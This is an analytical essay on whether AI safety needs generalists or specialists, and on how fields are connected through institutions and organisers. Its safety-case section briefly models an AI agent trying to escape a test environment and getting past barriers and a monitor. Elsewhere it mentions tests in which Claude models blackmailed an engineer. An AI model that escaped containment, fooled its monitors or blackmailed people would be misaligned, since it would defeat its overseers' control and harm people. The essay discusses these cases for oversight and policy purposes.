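Someone who wrote only about integral equations scores 1, and someone who split their papers equally between integral equations and Fourier analysis scores 0.75. The study counts the top tenth of people as working in fast-moving areas and everyone else as working in slow ones.

The study followed a full sample of 6,358 mathematicians from 1980 to 2000. It excluded Soviet authors and papers with a Soviet co-author, so that the results would not simply reflect privileged access. In the 1980s, the generalists had done slightly better than the specialists, averaging about 0.56 papers among the most-cited 5%, against 0.36. To remove this head start, Teodoridis and colleagues also built a smaller sample of 2,038 specialists and 2,038 generalists with similar publication records before the collapse.

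Their *triple-difference* design compares each mathematician's output before and after the collapse, then compares that change between specialists and generalists, and then compares the gap between fast and slow areas. This cancels out anything that affected all specialists equally or everyone in the fast areas equally.

The main measure of output counts each paper as one, plus one for each citation it had received by 2014. The table shows the change in each group's output implied by the full-sample estimates, with generalists in slow areas set at 100.

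| | Slow areas | Fast areas |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 100 | 64 |
| Specialists | 78 | 90 |

Specialists lost about 22% relative to generalists in slow areas and gained about 42% in fast ones (90 against 64). The 83% gain that the study reports for specialists compares the fast-area result with the slow-area one (1.42 ÷ 0.78), so it does not measure their lead over generalists in fast areas.

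The gaps are smaller in a plain count of papers. Specialists published 8% fewer papers than generalists in slow areas, and their relative gain in fast areas was 37%, measured the same way as the 83%. So specialists in fast areas increased both the number of their papers and the citations each one received. In the matched sample, the relative gain for specialists in fast areas was somewhat larger.

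Teodoridis and colleagues think specialists and generalists combined ideas in different ways. When a field is producing many new results, the best opportunities are to combine them with one another or with what the field already knows, and specialists can see those opportunities sooner. In a slower-moving field, specialists gradually use up the good combinations of familiar ideas, and researchers who can borrow from neighboring fields have the advantage.

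Competition probably made the difference larger. In fast areas, generalists had a quarter to a third fewer collaborators than generalists in slow areas, while specialists gained collaborators. If two people have similar ideas and one attracts better co-authors, the other may never get the credit.

The gap between the groups was not already widening before 1989. The results also hold for mathematicians in Japan, where there is no record of Soviet mathematicians arriving to compete for jobs. Both findings make the study unusually good evidence that specialists have an advantage in faster-moving fields.

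The evidence about slow areas is weaker. Any lasting advantage for generalists in slow areas should have existed in the 1980s too, but the estimate measures a change after 1989, in areas chosen because relatively little happened to them. Generalists may have moved some of their effort out of the fast areas once competition there increased, or the slow areas may have changed in a way that the ranking doesn't capture.

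### What it costs to leave a field

The mathematicians' breadth was a settled habit, whereas Gates's advice is about a *pivot*, a researcher's move away from the subjects of their earlier work. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured pivots in 25.8 million papers.

They compared the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that its author's previous papers cited. Write the number of citations to each journal as a list, a for the new paper and b for the earlier ones. Then

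pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. The score is 0 if the new paper draws on the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it draws on none of them.

A paper counts as high-impact if it is among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Hill and colleagues call this drop the *pivot penalty*.

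Part of the gap reflects who pivots. If people whose work is going badly are more likely to try something new, their papers will do worse whether or not pivoting itself hurts. Comparing each researcher's papers with their other papers removes fixed differences between researchers, and this makes the penalty less steep but does not eliminate it.

A researcher might still choose to move at a bad moment, so Hill and colleagues also looked at moves prompted by outside events. After a journal retracted a paper, researchers who had built on it moved further from their previous subjects, and the impact of their work fell. This test isn't perfect, since losing the basis for earlier research could harm a researcher's work even without a change of subject.

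The COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers from many disciplines to a new subject, and their papers about the virus attracted a lot of attention. Even so, researchers who had moved furthest from their previous work did worse than those who were already close to the subject.

Collaboration does not seem to remove the penalty, which appears in teams of different sizes and when researchers bring in co-authors they have not worked with before. This weakens the idea that a newcomer only needs to find a specialist to write with, although the data do not distinguish a co-author who shaped the question from one who joined at the end.

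The likely explanation is that researchers' expertise, reputation and contacts belong to the community they leave. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctoral students who had changed discipline received about as many citations as those who had not. This fits the explanation, since these students had little reputation to lose.

Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report on a review they commissioned of the pivot research. The reviewer praised the data but thought the work had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. Rewards for an unfamiliar kind of paper might arrive later, and journals' preferences might have changed. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals in place of fields, because someone who starts reading a different set of journals on the same subject will seem to have moved further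 than they have.

### When the new knowledge comes from outside

In 2010 Microsoft released Kinect, an accessory for its Xbox games console that tracked players' movements so they could control games without holding anything. Hackers soon got it to work with ordinary computers, which gave researchers a cheap motion sensor. In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis treat its arrival in research as unanticipated, so researchers could not have chosen their earlier subjects to prepare for it.

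Nagle and Teodoridis (2020), in *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge*, used the arrival of Kinect, a new motion-sensing technology, to compare researchers of similar ability who had never worked on motion sensing. Those who had published on a wider range of subjects were more successful at bringing Kinect into their research. Teodoridis (2021), in *Stop underestimating the role of generalists in innovation*, reports that generalists were three times as likely as specialists to use it. Their Kinect papers were also nearly four times as likely to be among the most-cited tenth.

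Researchers matched on ability can still differ in other ways. For example, those who publish on many subjects may just enjoy trying new equipment. Nagle and Teodoridis found that age, culture and intellectual freedom were all associated with successful diversification, so at least some of the advantage of breadth could come from the circumstances that allow it.

Teodoridis worked on both this study and the one on mathematicians, and the results are compatible. The Soviet papers were new work in subjects the specialists already knew, so deep knowledge helped them understand and use it. Kinect came from the games industry, none of the researchers in the comparison had relevant experience, and deep knowledge of a subject doesn't help much in recognising that a gaming device could be useful to it.

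Inventors may face something similar. *The Renaissance Man is not dead!* (2015) argues that generalists contribute most to a team when the work is uncertain. The comparison holds the team's variety of knowledge constant, so the claimed benefit comes from having some of that variety in one person. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) follows 2,094 high-energy physicists from 2000 to 2019 and finds that those with more varied knowledge and contacts changed research area more. This shows that they were more adaptable, but not that their work was better.

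### Machine learning after 2012

A field can also change so much that its existing expertise loses value. Teodoridis and colleagues thought that specialists might have no advantage then, and said that their results might not apply. Machine learning changed in this way in the 2010s. In December 2012, researchers presented AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in photographs much better than earlier systems. Within a few years, deep learning had displaced many of the statistical methods on which established researchers had built their careers.

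Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. For each year, they scored from 0 to 100 how closely a person's new papers resembled their earlier ones. They measured a paper's impact by its citation rank among all papers at the same conference that year.

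After 2012, a new paper that was ten points closer to its author's past work ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in impact. This effect was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and grew to about 2.8 percentile points by 2022. However, researchers whose new work was ten points closer to their past work published about 0.28 more papers a year. Researchers who had published the most, and those in long-established teams, changed direction least.

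Staying on unfashionable topics explains only about a fifth of the effect, because persistent researchers also received fewer citations than other people who wrote on the same topic in the same year.

Bao and colleagues do not claim to have shown that changing direction caused the greater impact. They also compared 926 pairs of researchers, one persistent and one adaptable, whose careers were similar before 2013. The persistent ones published about 0.84 more papers a year. Their papers had slightly less impact, but that difference could be due to chance.

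This may not contradict the pivot penalty, because hardly anyone in this sample left machine learning. A researcher who switched from older statistical methods to neural networks for classifying images would count as having moved, yet would keep the same colleagues and conferences. The data also cover only papers that the two conferences accepted, so if someone spent a year on a new approach and the paper was rejected, their measured output would fall but the average impact of their work would not.

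For a machine-learning researcher, then, the lesson may be to specialise in problems rather than methods. Bao and colleagues found that the further people moved from their old work, the higher their impact per paper but the lower their total output weighted by impact, with no ideal middle point. Whether people did better by moving or staying depends on whether one excellent paper is worth more than several decent ones.

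### How far this applies to AI safety

The mathematicians are the best-studied group and perhaps the least like AI safety researchers. An algebraist who takes up geometry already knows what a proof is and how to check one, whereas a lawyer who takes up machine learning has to learn a different standard of evidence. The greater difference between fields makes breadth harder to acquire, but it could make breadth more valuable, because fewer people will have tried the same combinations. We cannot tell from the study which effect is larger.

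The pivot penalty is limited in a different way, because it measures how far people depart from their own past work, and an established generalist can cross between fields without departing from it much. Suppose there are only two journals, one in law and one in machine learning. One author has cited only the law journal, and another has cited both equally.

| New paper cites | Pivot for the lawyer | Pivot for the generalist |
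|---|---|---|
| Law only | 0 | 0.29 |
| Both equally | 0.29 | 0 |
| Machine learning only | 1 | 0.29 |

A paper that integrates both fields is not a pivot for a generalist. The penalty may therefore fall mostly on people who are becoming generalists, and it is weak evidence about people who already are. It is directly relevant to Gates's advice, since a sociologist who takes up technical safety research is making close to the largest possible pivot.

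Citations may be the wrong thing to measure. A psychologist who stays in her field could write a string of well-cited papers that do nothing for AI safety. If she moves into AI safety, her papers might be cited less but be more useful to people trying to make AI systems safe. Hill and colleagues' results are a reason for her to expect a hard few years, and for a funder to expect a lower success rate, but they don't settle whether the move is worth it.

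AI safety is also young. It had almost no specialists in 2016, so nearly everyone who entered it came from another field. The penalty for newcomers could be smaller than in an established science, where they compete with people who have worked on its problems for decades. The penalty probably grows as the field gains specialists.

The effect of the pace of change is more complicated, because the fields that AI safety draws on move at different speeds. Machine learning moves fast, much as the most exposed areas of mathematics did in the 1990s, which suggests that specialists should do most of the research on training methods or interpretability. A lawyer who spends half her time on machine learning will struggle to keep up with these specialists, who will also have first choice of collaborators.

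Legal theory and moral philosophy usually change more slowly. Language models reached those fields more as Kinect did, from outside and with little warning. The evidence from Kinect suggests that scholars with varied backgrounds would be the quickest to see what the new technology means for their own subject. But the law on AI itself no longer changes slowly. Courts are now hearing cases about the Hugging Face attack, and as rulings accumulate, this area may start to favour specialists too.

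So the evidence fits a division of labor rather than one rule for the whole field. Specialists would do most of the machine-learning work, while people who know some machine learning would take on questions where they face little competition from specialists, such as what an AI agent should do when the law is unclear. This is an inference from a handful of studies of other subjects, and it could easily be wrong.

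The data behind most of these studies also come from before 2023. Jones's argument depends on a limit to how fast people can absorb what others know. A lawyer can now ask a language model to explain a machine-learning paper and check her summary of it. That might help her gain breadth, but it might also make trespassing easier if the explanations leave her overconfident.

### What would settle it

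To compare generalists and specialists directly, a funder could collect several hundred research questions that involve both law and machine learning, and randomly assign each to one generalist, to a lawyer and an engineer working together, or to a specialist working alone. Every project would get the same total number of paid hours, so that pairs would not benefit from working twice as long. Experts in both fields would judge the results without knowing who had produced them.

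The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose the judges found 20% of the generalists' projects useful and 40% of the pairs'. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the funder would need about 80 projects in each group, or 240 altogether. Smaller differences would require many more.

The design gives everyone a question that somebody else has already asked, so if generalists are most useful for noticing questions, the trial would miss their main contribution. The funder could instead give some participants only a broad subject, such as AI agents that handle money, and ask the judges to rate their questions as well as their answers. It should also count the projects that led nowhere, since most of those never appear in published papers.

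A cheaper study would use a sudden event, as the work on Soviet mathematics did. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised legal questions that few people had expected to face so soon. Researchers could take legal scholars who had similar publication records before the attack, except that some had also published in computer science, and compare what they wrote afterwards. Citations would take years to accumulate, but researchers could check much sooner whose technical claims were correct and whose arguments the courts used.

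## The case for connecting fields through institutions

Some researchers think AI safety should rely less on individuals to connect its fields and more on laboratories, conferences and shared documents, because individuals leave. When a lawyer who knows machine learning takes a job elsewhere, the engineers she advised lose her contacts as well as her advice.

Individuals also can't connect many fields at once. Eight groups make 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2), so joining every pair through someone who knows both fields could take 28 people. If all eight groups can use the same document, each group only has to understand that document, so eight links are enough. A ninth group would add eight pairs but only one link.

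This arithmetic holds only if groups with little in common can use the same document or work in the same laboratory. Historians and sociologists of science have studied cases where they did.

### Trading zones

The historian Peter Galison points out in *Trading Zone* that theorists, experimenters and instrument builders in physics have separate journals and conferences. Theorists and experimenters often disagree about which entities exist and what would prove that they do. These groups still work together all the time, although some philosophical accounts of science imply that groups this different should hardly be able to communicate.

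Galison borrows his explanation from anthropologists who study trade between cultures. Two groups can agree on rules of exchange even if they value the goods for different reasons and disagree about what the exchange means. A *trading zone* is a partly physical, partly symbolic setting where groups coordinate in this way without becoming alike. They often develop a limited shared language, which may start as a jargon for one purpose, grow into a pidgin and eventually become a creole rich enough for poetry.

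The best-known example is the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, where physicists and electrical engineers developed radar during the Second World War. At first they could barely communicate. Joho the Blog's *Berkman Lunch* (2007), a set of notes on a talk by Galison, records that the engineers taught the physicists to think of the task as providing a "black box". The physicists could then work out what a component would put out for a given input without having to describe everything that happened inside it. The physicists supplied theory that helped the engineers design microwave circuits. After the war, some of the physicists used the black-box approach in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact.

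Galison also argues that science is stable because it is disunified. Theory, experiment and instruments don't all change at the same time, so when one changes abruptly, work in the others can continue. Something similar could be true of AI safety. If engineers abandoned today's training methods, negligence law and the methods of experimental psychology would remain, which is a reason not to train everyone in every field.

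The Radiation Laboratory had an urgent wartime goal and government funding, and it closed soon after the war ended. *Large-scale innovative projects as temporary trading zones* uses it as a model for temporary arrangements. The laboratory is good evidence that a shared setting can connect fields quickly, but weaker evidence that the connection lasts.

### Boundary objects

A natural history museum is a better example of a lasting connection. Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist and heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley in 1908. She chose Joseph Grinnell as its director. He was a zoologist who wanted to know how the environment affects evolution, and he needed thousands of specimens with exact records of where they came from. He depended on other people to get these specimens. *Boundary Objects* lists Alexander, university administrators,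 amateur collectors and trappers among those people, all with their own concerns.

Star and Griesemer's *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989) examines how these people cooperated without agreeing on what the museum was for. Part of their answer is the *boundary object*, something flexible enough for each group to adapt to its own needs but stable enough for all of them to recognise. For example, a dead squirrel might have meant a payment to a trapper, while Grinnell treated it as evidence about a habitat.

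Star and Griesemer distinguish four types:

- repositories, such as the museum's collection, from which people can take what they need
- ideal types, such as a general description of a species, which leave out local detail
- coincident boundaries, such as the outline of California, which different groups fill in differently
- standardised forms, such as the record a collector completes for each animal

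The other part of their answer is that Grinnell standardised the work. Collectors could have any motive, but they had to follow precise rules about what to preserve and write down. The museum connected these groups for longer than any individual could have. Fifty years after Grinnell died in 1939, it still taught his methods, and its field manuals resembled his course handouts from 1913.

Star and Griesemer acknowledge that they tell the director's and patron's stories much more fully than the collectors'. The museum may have looked less harmonious to a trapper than it does in their account. It also had one rich patron and a director who stayed for three decades, so its rules were well established before anyone had to apply them without the director who wrote them.

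### The safety case as a shared document

Some AI safety researchers have proposed the *safety case* as a boundary object for their field. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers in older industries already write them. In the United States, for example, designers of a new nuclear reactor must show that core damage would occur less than once in 10,000 years on average.

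Suppose an AI company wants to test an agent in a closed environment, as OpenAI was doing before the Hugging Face attack. Its safety case might claim that the agent will almost never get out and break into someone else's computers. With invented numbers, the argument could run as follows. The company does 10,000 test runs a year, and the agent tries to get out in 1 of every 1,000. The barriers around the environment fail to stop 1 attempt in 100, and a monitoring system misses 1 in 20 of the attempts that get through. Then

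expected break-ins per year = 10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 0.005

or one every 200 years. An engineer, a lawyer and a regulator would each look for something different in this argument.

| What the safety case states | Engineer | Lawyer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent will try to get out about 10 times a year | Which tasks provoke the attempts? | The company foresaw the danger, which matters in a negligence suit | Do other companies count attempts in the same way? |
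| The barriers fail 1 time in 100 | Where is the weak point? | Could the company have afforded a better precaution? | Can an outside tester reproduce this figure? |
| The monitor misses 1 in 20 of the rest | Would an agent that beats the barriers also fool the monitor? | Did anyone check this before the company relied on it? | Is the evidence good enough to allow the tests? |

The answer to the engineer's last question could change everyone's reading. If any agent clever enough to beat the barriers can also fool the monitor, the monitor adds nothing, and the expected number of break-ins rises from 0.005 to 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. The lawyer and the regulator don't need to understand how the monitor works to see that this makes the company's position much worse.

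The same feature creates a problem that Grinnell's forms did not have. A company's lawyers may not want its engineers to write down that they expect ten escape attempts a year, because a plaintiff could later use the sentence in court. The engineers might then write something vaguer and less useful to the regulator. A law that protected candid safety cases from use in lawsuits would help, but it would also take evidence away from victims.

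The numbers are also much harder to obtain for a new AI agent than for a nuclear plant. Plant designers can rely on well-tested physics, but no comparable science predicts what the agent will do. Supporters of the proposal accept this, and for very advanced systems they treat a convincing safety case as a research goal. A theorist could start from the weakest step in the argument, such as the assumption that the barriers and the monitor fail independently.

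In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, Star complained that people using her concept of boundary objects had focused on the different ways groups interpret an object. The concept also covered how the groups organise their work around the object, and how they move between a loose common version and their own precise ones. By that standard, a safety case that a company files once and nobody reopens is not a boundary object, even if many professions could read it.

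### AI safety as a "space between fields"

Some sociologists think AI safety as a whole already works like a trading zone. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper on the programme of the American Sociological Association's August 2026 meeting, calls it a "space between fields", where universities, AI companies, non-profits and governments collaborate and exchange resources.

One paper examines how technical experiments make speculative risks from rogue AI tangible. It identifies several methods, including stress tests and "existence proofs". The tests in which Claude models blackmailed an engineer are presumably existence proofs, because a single case shows that the behaviour can happen. Lawyers and officials can also discuss such a result without first taking a position on superintelligence.

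Another study maps co-authorship and finds that individual researchers with "hybrid credentials" connect the academic and commercial worlds. The remaining study looks at how employers describe themselves and their ideal candidates in job advertisements. The paper concludes that the ambiguities of AI safety are useful, and that we should not take them as signs of immaturity or deception.

The abstract gives no sample sizes and no comparison with another field. Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025) describes a talk on an earlier version of the work on job advertisements, in which the sociologists Gil Eyal and Anna Thieser discussed 168 postings from the careers site 80,000 Hours. Employers wanted people with academic rigour who could innovate like a company, and independent thinkers who worked well in teams. But many employers outside AI safety also ask for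 people who are both independent and good in teams. Discussing a related study of co-authors, Thieser said that a comparison with another area would help show whether AI safety's position is special or typical.

Berman, Williams and Cohen (2025) offer some support for the claim that ambiguity is useful. They argue that AI researchers move between disciplines and sectors more easily because nobody has fixed what "AI" means. A vague term can bring philosophers and engineers together, but it is less useful to a court deciding whether a company's tests were safe enough, so a trading zone eventually needs more exact terms.

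### A conference and a report

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), whose president is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, holds an annual conference meant to bring the safety and ethics communities together. According to SRI's *The path to safe, ethical AI*, speakers at the first conference, held in Paris in February 2025, included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Gillian Hadfield, whose work on contracts and AI draws on law and economics. SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) reports that the economist Joseph Stiglitz also spoke, and disputed that markets alone would produce good outcomes from AI.

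*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence than a varied list of speakers, which does not show that the audience went on to work together. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, recruited mainly through the 2026 conference, and interviewed 17 of them. The respondents' main areas were technical research (32), sociotechnical research, which studies AI together with the people and organisations that use it (26), governance (25) and normative questions such as ethics (10). The conference therefore seems to reach several disciplines, although Bo and colleagues also recruited elsewhere to fill gaps.

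Interviewees liked having such a conference but thought it did little to connect people. One said the attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year", and another said the safety groups have "money and presence". These are the views of a few volunteers, most of whom already had some experience of research with human participants. The survey also found that technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less often than sociotechnical and governance researchers, even though 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one area.

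The survey was mainly about why AI safety and ethics researchers do so little research with human participants. Respondents rated how much different obstacles had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (highly). The average was 2.6 for lack of time, 2.3 for lack of funding and 1.7 for lack of collaborators. A conference mostly helps researchers find collaborators. One interviewee had designed a $300,000 neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, but could not run it after losing a grant. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000.

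This supports the stronger claim that institutions provide money and services as well as introductions. For example, non-profits and companies often have no ethics board to approve research on people. A manager at one non-profit got around this by paying for students to do the research at universities. A well-connected generalist could have suggested that arrangement, but would still have needed a university with an ethics board.

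The International AI Safety Report connects fields through a document, a government-backed shared account of what researchers know about AI risks. It does not recommend particular policies, so people who disagree about regulation can still work on it together. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chaired both the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The senior advisers to the first included the economist Daron Acemoglu, the sociologist Alondra Nelson and John McDermid, an engineer who works on safety-critical systems. As with the conference, a computer scientist led the work and some of the prominent names came from other disciplines, but we can infer little from this about how much each discipline influenced the text.

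The report may do more to connect fields by identifying gaps in research. Bo and colleagues note that the 2025 edition called for records of how much harm deepfakes do and for experiments on whether AI can manipulate people. A psychologist could read this as a request for her skills, and a funder could cite it to justify paying her.

### What independence cost AI safety, and what it gained

AI safety has long had its own institutions, but it built many of them outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a parallel world in which young researchers train, find funding and publish without leaving the community. The criticism comes from within that world, since Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the largest funders there.

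Close friendships and shared funders can make a popular idea look better supported than it is. Researchers in natural language processing, an older academic field that studies how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" existing methods because they don't engage with academic conferences. Other critics liken research on whether AI systems scheme against their users to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when enthusiastic researchers read too much into the animals' behavior. Most papers on scheming come from a small group of people who already expected powerful AI soon, which makes similar mistakes more likely.

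Universities also have ways of earning outsiders' trust, such as peer review and long training. A regulator who receives a safety case from a company has reason to want a reviewer who doesn't live with the people who wrote it or get money from the same funder.

The reply is that universities did not want AI safety when its researchers needed somewhere to work. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics regarded the subject as "very fringe". People who had waited for a department's approval would have started years later. Independent groups can also move faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, says that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is also not always worth the wait, since some overworked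 reviewers leave the reviewing to ChatGPT.

The argument about starting early convincingly justifies a decision people made when they had few alternatives, but computer science departments now have plenty of students who want to work on AI safety. The argument from speed is weaker than it looks, because researchers throughout machine learning post papers online before review and submit them to conferences later. An AI safety group could do the same and get both early readers and outside criticism. Krueger once listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places, including that everybody they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

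*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a coherent community with shared values and methods, which seems to contradict the picture of AI safety as a space between fields. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a close-knit core can still trade with the companies and governments around it. Shared assumptions will make it easy for members to work together, but they could also make it harder for a sociologist or a contract lawyer to join.

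### Who translates

Even when a laboratory or a document connects groups, they still need people who can explain one group to another. After Galison's talk in 2007, the innovation researcher Eric von Hippel remarked that someone is often translating when engineers talk to outsiders, and asked for the general principles. According to Joho the Blog, Galison replied that there may be no generic solution.

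Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues (2012) call the skill such people need *interactional expertise*. An interactional expert has learned another community's language well enough to discuss matters such as research strategy. A lawyer with this skill could ask whether the barriers and the monitor in a safety case might fail together, even if she could not build either.

Evidence from AI safety also suggests that individuals connect institutions. *What holds AI safety together?*, a network study that Thieser worked on, covers 200 papers. Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation across those papers, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter of authors ranked by importance as brokers. Some of this is built into the measure, since an author with several papers has more chances to change employer and to gain co-authors. Still, the result fits the sociologists' finding that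 people with hybrid credentials connect universities with companies.

Supporters of institutions can answer that a good institution produces its own translators between fields. Physicists learned to think like engineers at the Radiation Laboratory, so it did not have to find physicists who already did. An institution that keeps training people can also replace those who leave.

But making translation an official job has its own risks. In *New game old rules*, Kislov and colleagues followed a partnership between a university and healthcare organisations in which boundary-spanners gained recognition. They argue that recognition gave individuals more authority but could erode the roles it was meant to establish. In AI safety, an engineer hired to explain safety cases to regulators might do so well that she is promoted to run a department, and the regulators would need a new contact.

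## The case that organisers are scarcer than researchers

Institutions that connect fields need people to run them, and some people think AI safety now lacks these organisers more than it lacks researchers.

Topaz, Covarrubias and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers*, set out this argument in April. They think the hardest posts to fill include programme managers, grantmakers, recruiters, chiefs of staff and founders. Their comparison with research, which here includes policy research, looks like this:

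| | Research | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Training programmes | about 20 | about 7 |
| People the programmes will train in 2026 | 2,000 to 2,500 | about 300 |
| People already doing the work | a few thousand | a few hundred |
| Qualified applicants for a post | often dozens | often 0 to 5, out of hundreds who apply |

The figures are the group's own. It projected the total for research, partly from data that end in late 2024. The applicant numbers come from its hiring experience and from organisations it does not name. The group also talked to about 30 senior people in the field over six months.

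The same post announced a training programme for organisers, the Generator Residency. Constellation, which provides a shared workspace for AI safety groups in Berkeley, runs it with Kairos, a non-profit that Topaz co-founded and co-directs. Kairos (2026) dates its change of strategy to February, two months before it made the argument in public. Kairos therefore had an interest in finding a shortage of organisers, although people who sincerely believed in one would also have started a programme.

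The training figures are weaker evidence of a shortage of organisers than they seem. The programmes train seven or eight researchers for every person they train for other roles, but the field employs something like ten researchers for every organiser, so the training is not obviously out of proportion to the jobs. Some people also attend several research programmes, so the total number of researchers trained may count them more than once.

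Few trainees become organisers. The 300 include journalists, future government staff and student group leaders, most of whom still want to do research. Topaz and colleagues estimate that the programmes lead to only 5 to 10 hires a year in *field-building*, which means recruiting, training and connecting people. Suppose 400 people work as organisers and one in ten leaves each year. Employers would then need 40 replacements a year just to keep that number steady, and would have to find most of them outside these programmes.

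### Why few people train as organisers

A would-be researcher can take an introductory course, then a technical bootcamp, then a mentored project, then a full-time fellowship. Each step teaches something and gives the next programme some evidence about the applicant. Topaz and colleagues see no similar path for organisers, who typically run a university group well and hope for a job offer.

Organisers also have no credential. Employers will not give an untested beginner a critical post, and beginners have few other places to prove themselves. The field has no system for matching people to posts, so employers rely on referrals and miss good candidates outside their networks. When AI safety was smaller, a newcomer could get noticed by starting a project, but there are now fewer obvious gaps to fill.

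Topaz and colleagues claim that organisers are harder to find than researchers, not that they are worth more. They say the field already has more good ideas than people to carry them out. They also expect funding to grow, and think AI might automate safety research sooner than most other work.

A shortage of organisers can hold back research too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring, points out that a good head of operations may let an organisation hire several more researchers. It also cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide. They distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year and often leave promising projects unfunded because they have no time to assess them.

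The review agrees that operations posts are among the hardest to fill, but this is not independent confirmation, because it gives the same estimate of research fellows and its author thanks Topaz for feedback. It also finds senior researchers and research managers scarce, which complicates the contrast with research. It finds no solid evidence of a shortage of founders, who are on Topaz and colleagues' list.

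A more independent inquiry came from a group of people trying to enter the field, who learned of the Kairos post only as they finished writing. They approached about 20 AI safety organisations and based their findings on seven interviews with staff and one written answer. One participant, who matches candidates to jobs, said about half of the roles handled in a given year were close to operations. But the leader of a small research organisation had recently filled such a post through a referral and did not consider hiring organisers a major problem.

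The interviewees saw a different shortage from the one Kairos saw. They thought there were plenty of motivated beginners but too few people with years of experience in management, government or communications. The Generator Residency mainly trains beginners, so if the interviewees are right, it will take a long time to produce the people employers want most.

### How much an organiser needs to know about AI safety

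The number of qualified applicants depends heavily on what "qualified" means. Topaz and colleagues require general competence, strong commitment to the cause (which they call "mission alignment") and a good knowledge of AI safety. Suppose 400 people apply for a post, of whom 20% are competent enough, 30% are committed enough and 10% know the field. If these qualities are unrelated, the number with all three is

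400 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 2.4

which is within the reported range. If the employer could teach newcomers about the field after hiring them, 24 people would qualify. The real gain would probably be smaller, since committed people are more likely to have read about AI safety already.

Several interview participants thought a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most organisers' jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgment takes years to develop. One organisation had hired a senior person with no experience of AI safety to deal with outside institutions. The new hire learned enough in weeks and was reportedly a great success.

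A manager at a think tank that covers dozens of subjects made a similar suggestion to Kairos, putting the time at two or three weeks. One of the post's authors replied that it can take months and often doesn't happen at all. In a small organisation, a programme manager makes strategic decisions every week, and newcomers tend to misjudge the field's priorities. Topaz and colleagues agree, however, that outsiders can do finance and legal work.

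*Talent Constraints* also takes the slower view of field-building, arguing that the work requires knowledge people can't get from reading groups or other fields. Its author had been around AI safety for only four months when it came out, which suggests that some newcomers can become useful quickly, at least with a full-time fellowship and a mentor, as the author had.

Both sides rely on a few hires they remember. Employers could learn more by recording how long each outside hire, including those who left, took to make decisions that colleagues trusted. Until somebody does this, I would treat "0 to 5 qualified applicants" as reflecting employers' requirements as much as the supply of people.

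### Applicants who can't get in

Many people are trying to become organisers and failing, which is the strongest reason to doubt the shortage. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes six months of trying to move into AI safety. Marais redesigned one AI safety organisation's events page and rebuilt another's website, both unpaid, while taking courses and attending conferences. People in the field kept saying that these skills were needed, but by June Marais had only some promising leads and no paid contract.

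A reader who works in communications replied that if demand were so high, people would not have to work for months without pay. The reader thought AI safety sounded more like publishing, which is famously hard to enter, and argued that employers should at least say they need *highly skilled* generalists.

Ben West, who was trying to hire such people, explained why it is hard to advertise for them. The word "senior" discourages talented young people, and "highly skilled" mostly selects for confidence. Asking trusted contacts for names works better, but West acknowledged that it excludes people outside that circle.

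Employers can face a shortage while rejecting many applicants if they need something rare or can't recognise it. In later interviews by the group that had spoken to AI safety employers, one organisation reported 670 applications for a single post. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance, far more than you would expect from Kairos's figure. But another organisation found that some candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly when given the actual work.

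Closed networks make both problems worse. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the notice for a panel on these careers, describes the way in as largely informal and dependent on referrals. The networks are not completely closed, since one of the panellists, Joping Chai, joined Apollo Research after working in consulting and for Singapore's government. Another organiser, commenting on Topaz and colleagues' post, had found many of the best staff by watching which volunteers got things done. This lets the employer see real work before hiring anyone, but it favours people who can afford to work unpaid, a problem related to Marais's complaint.

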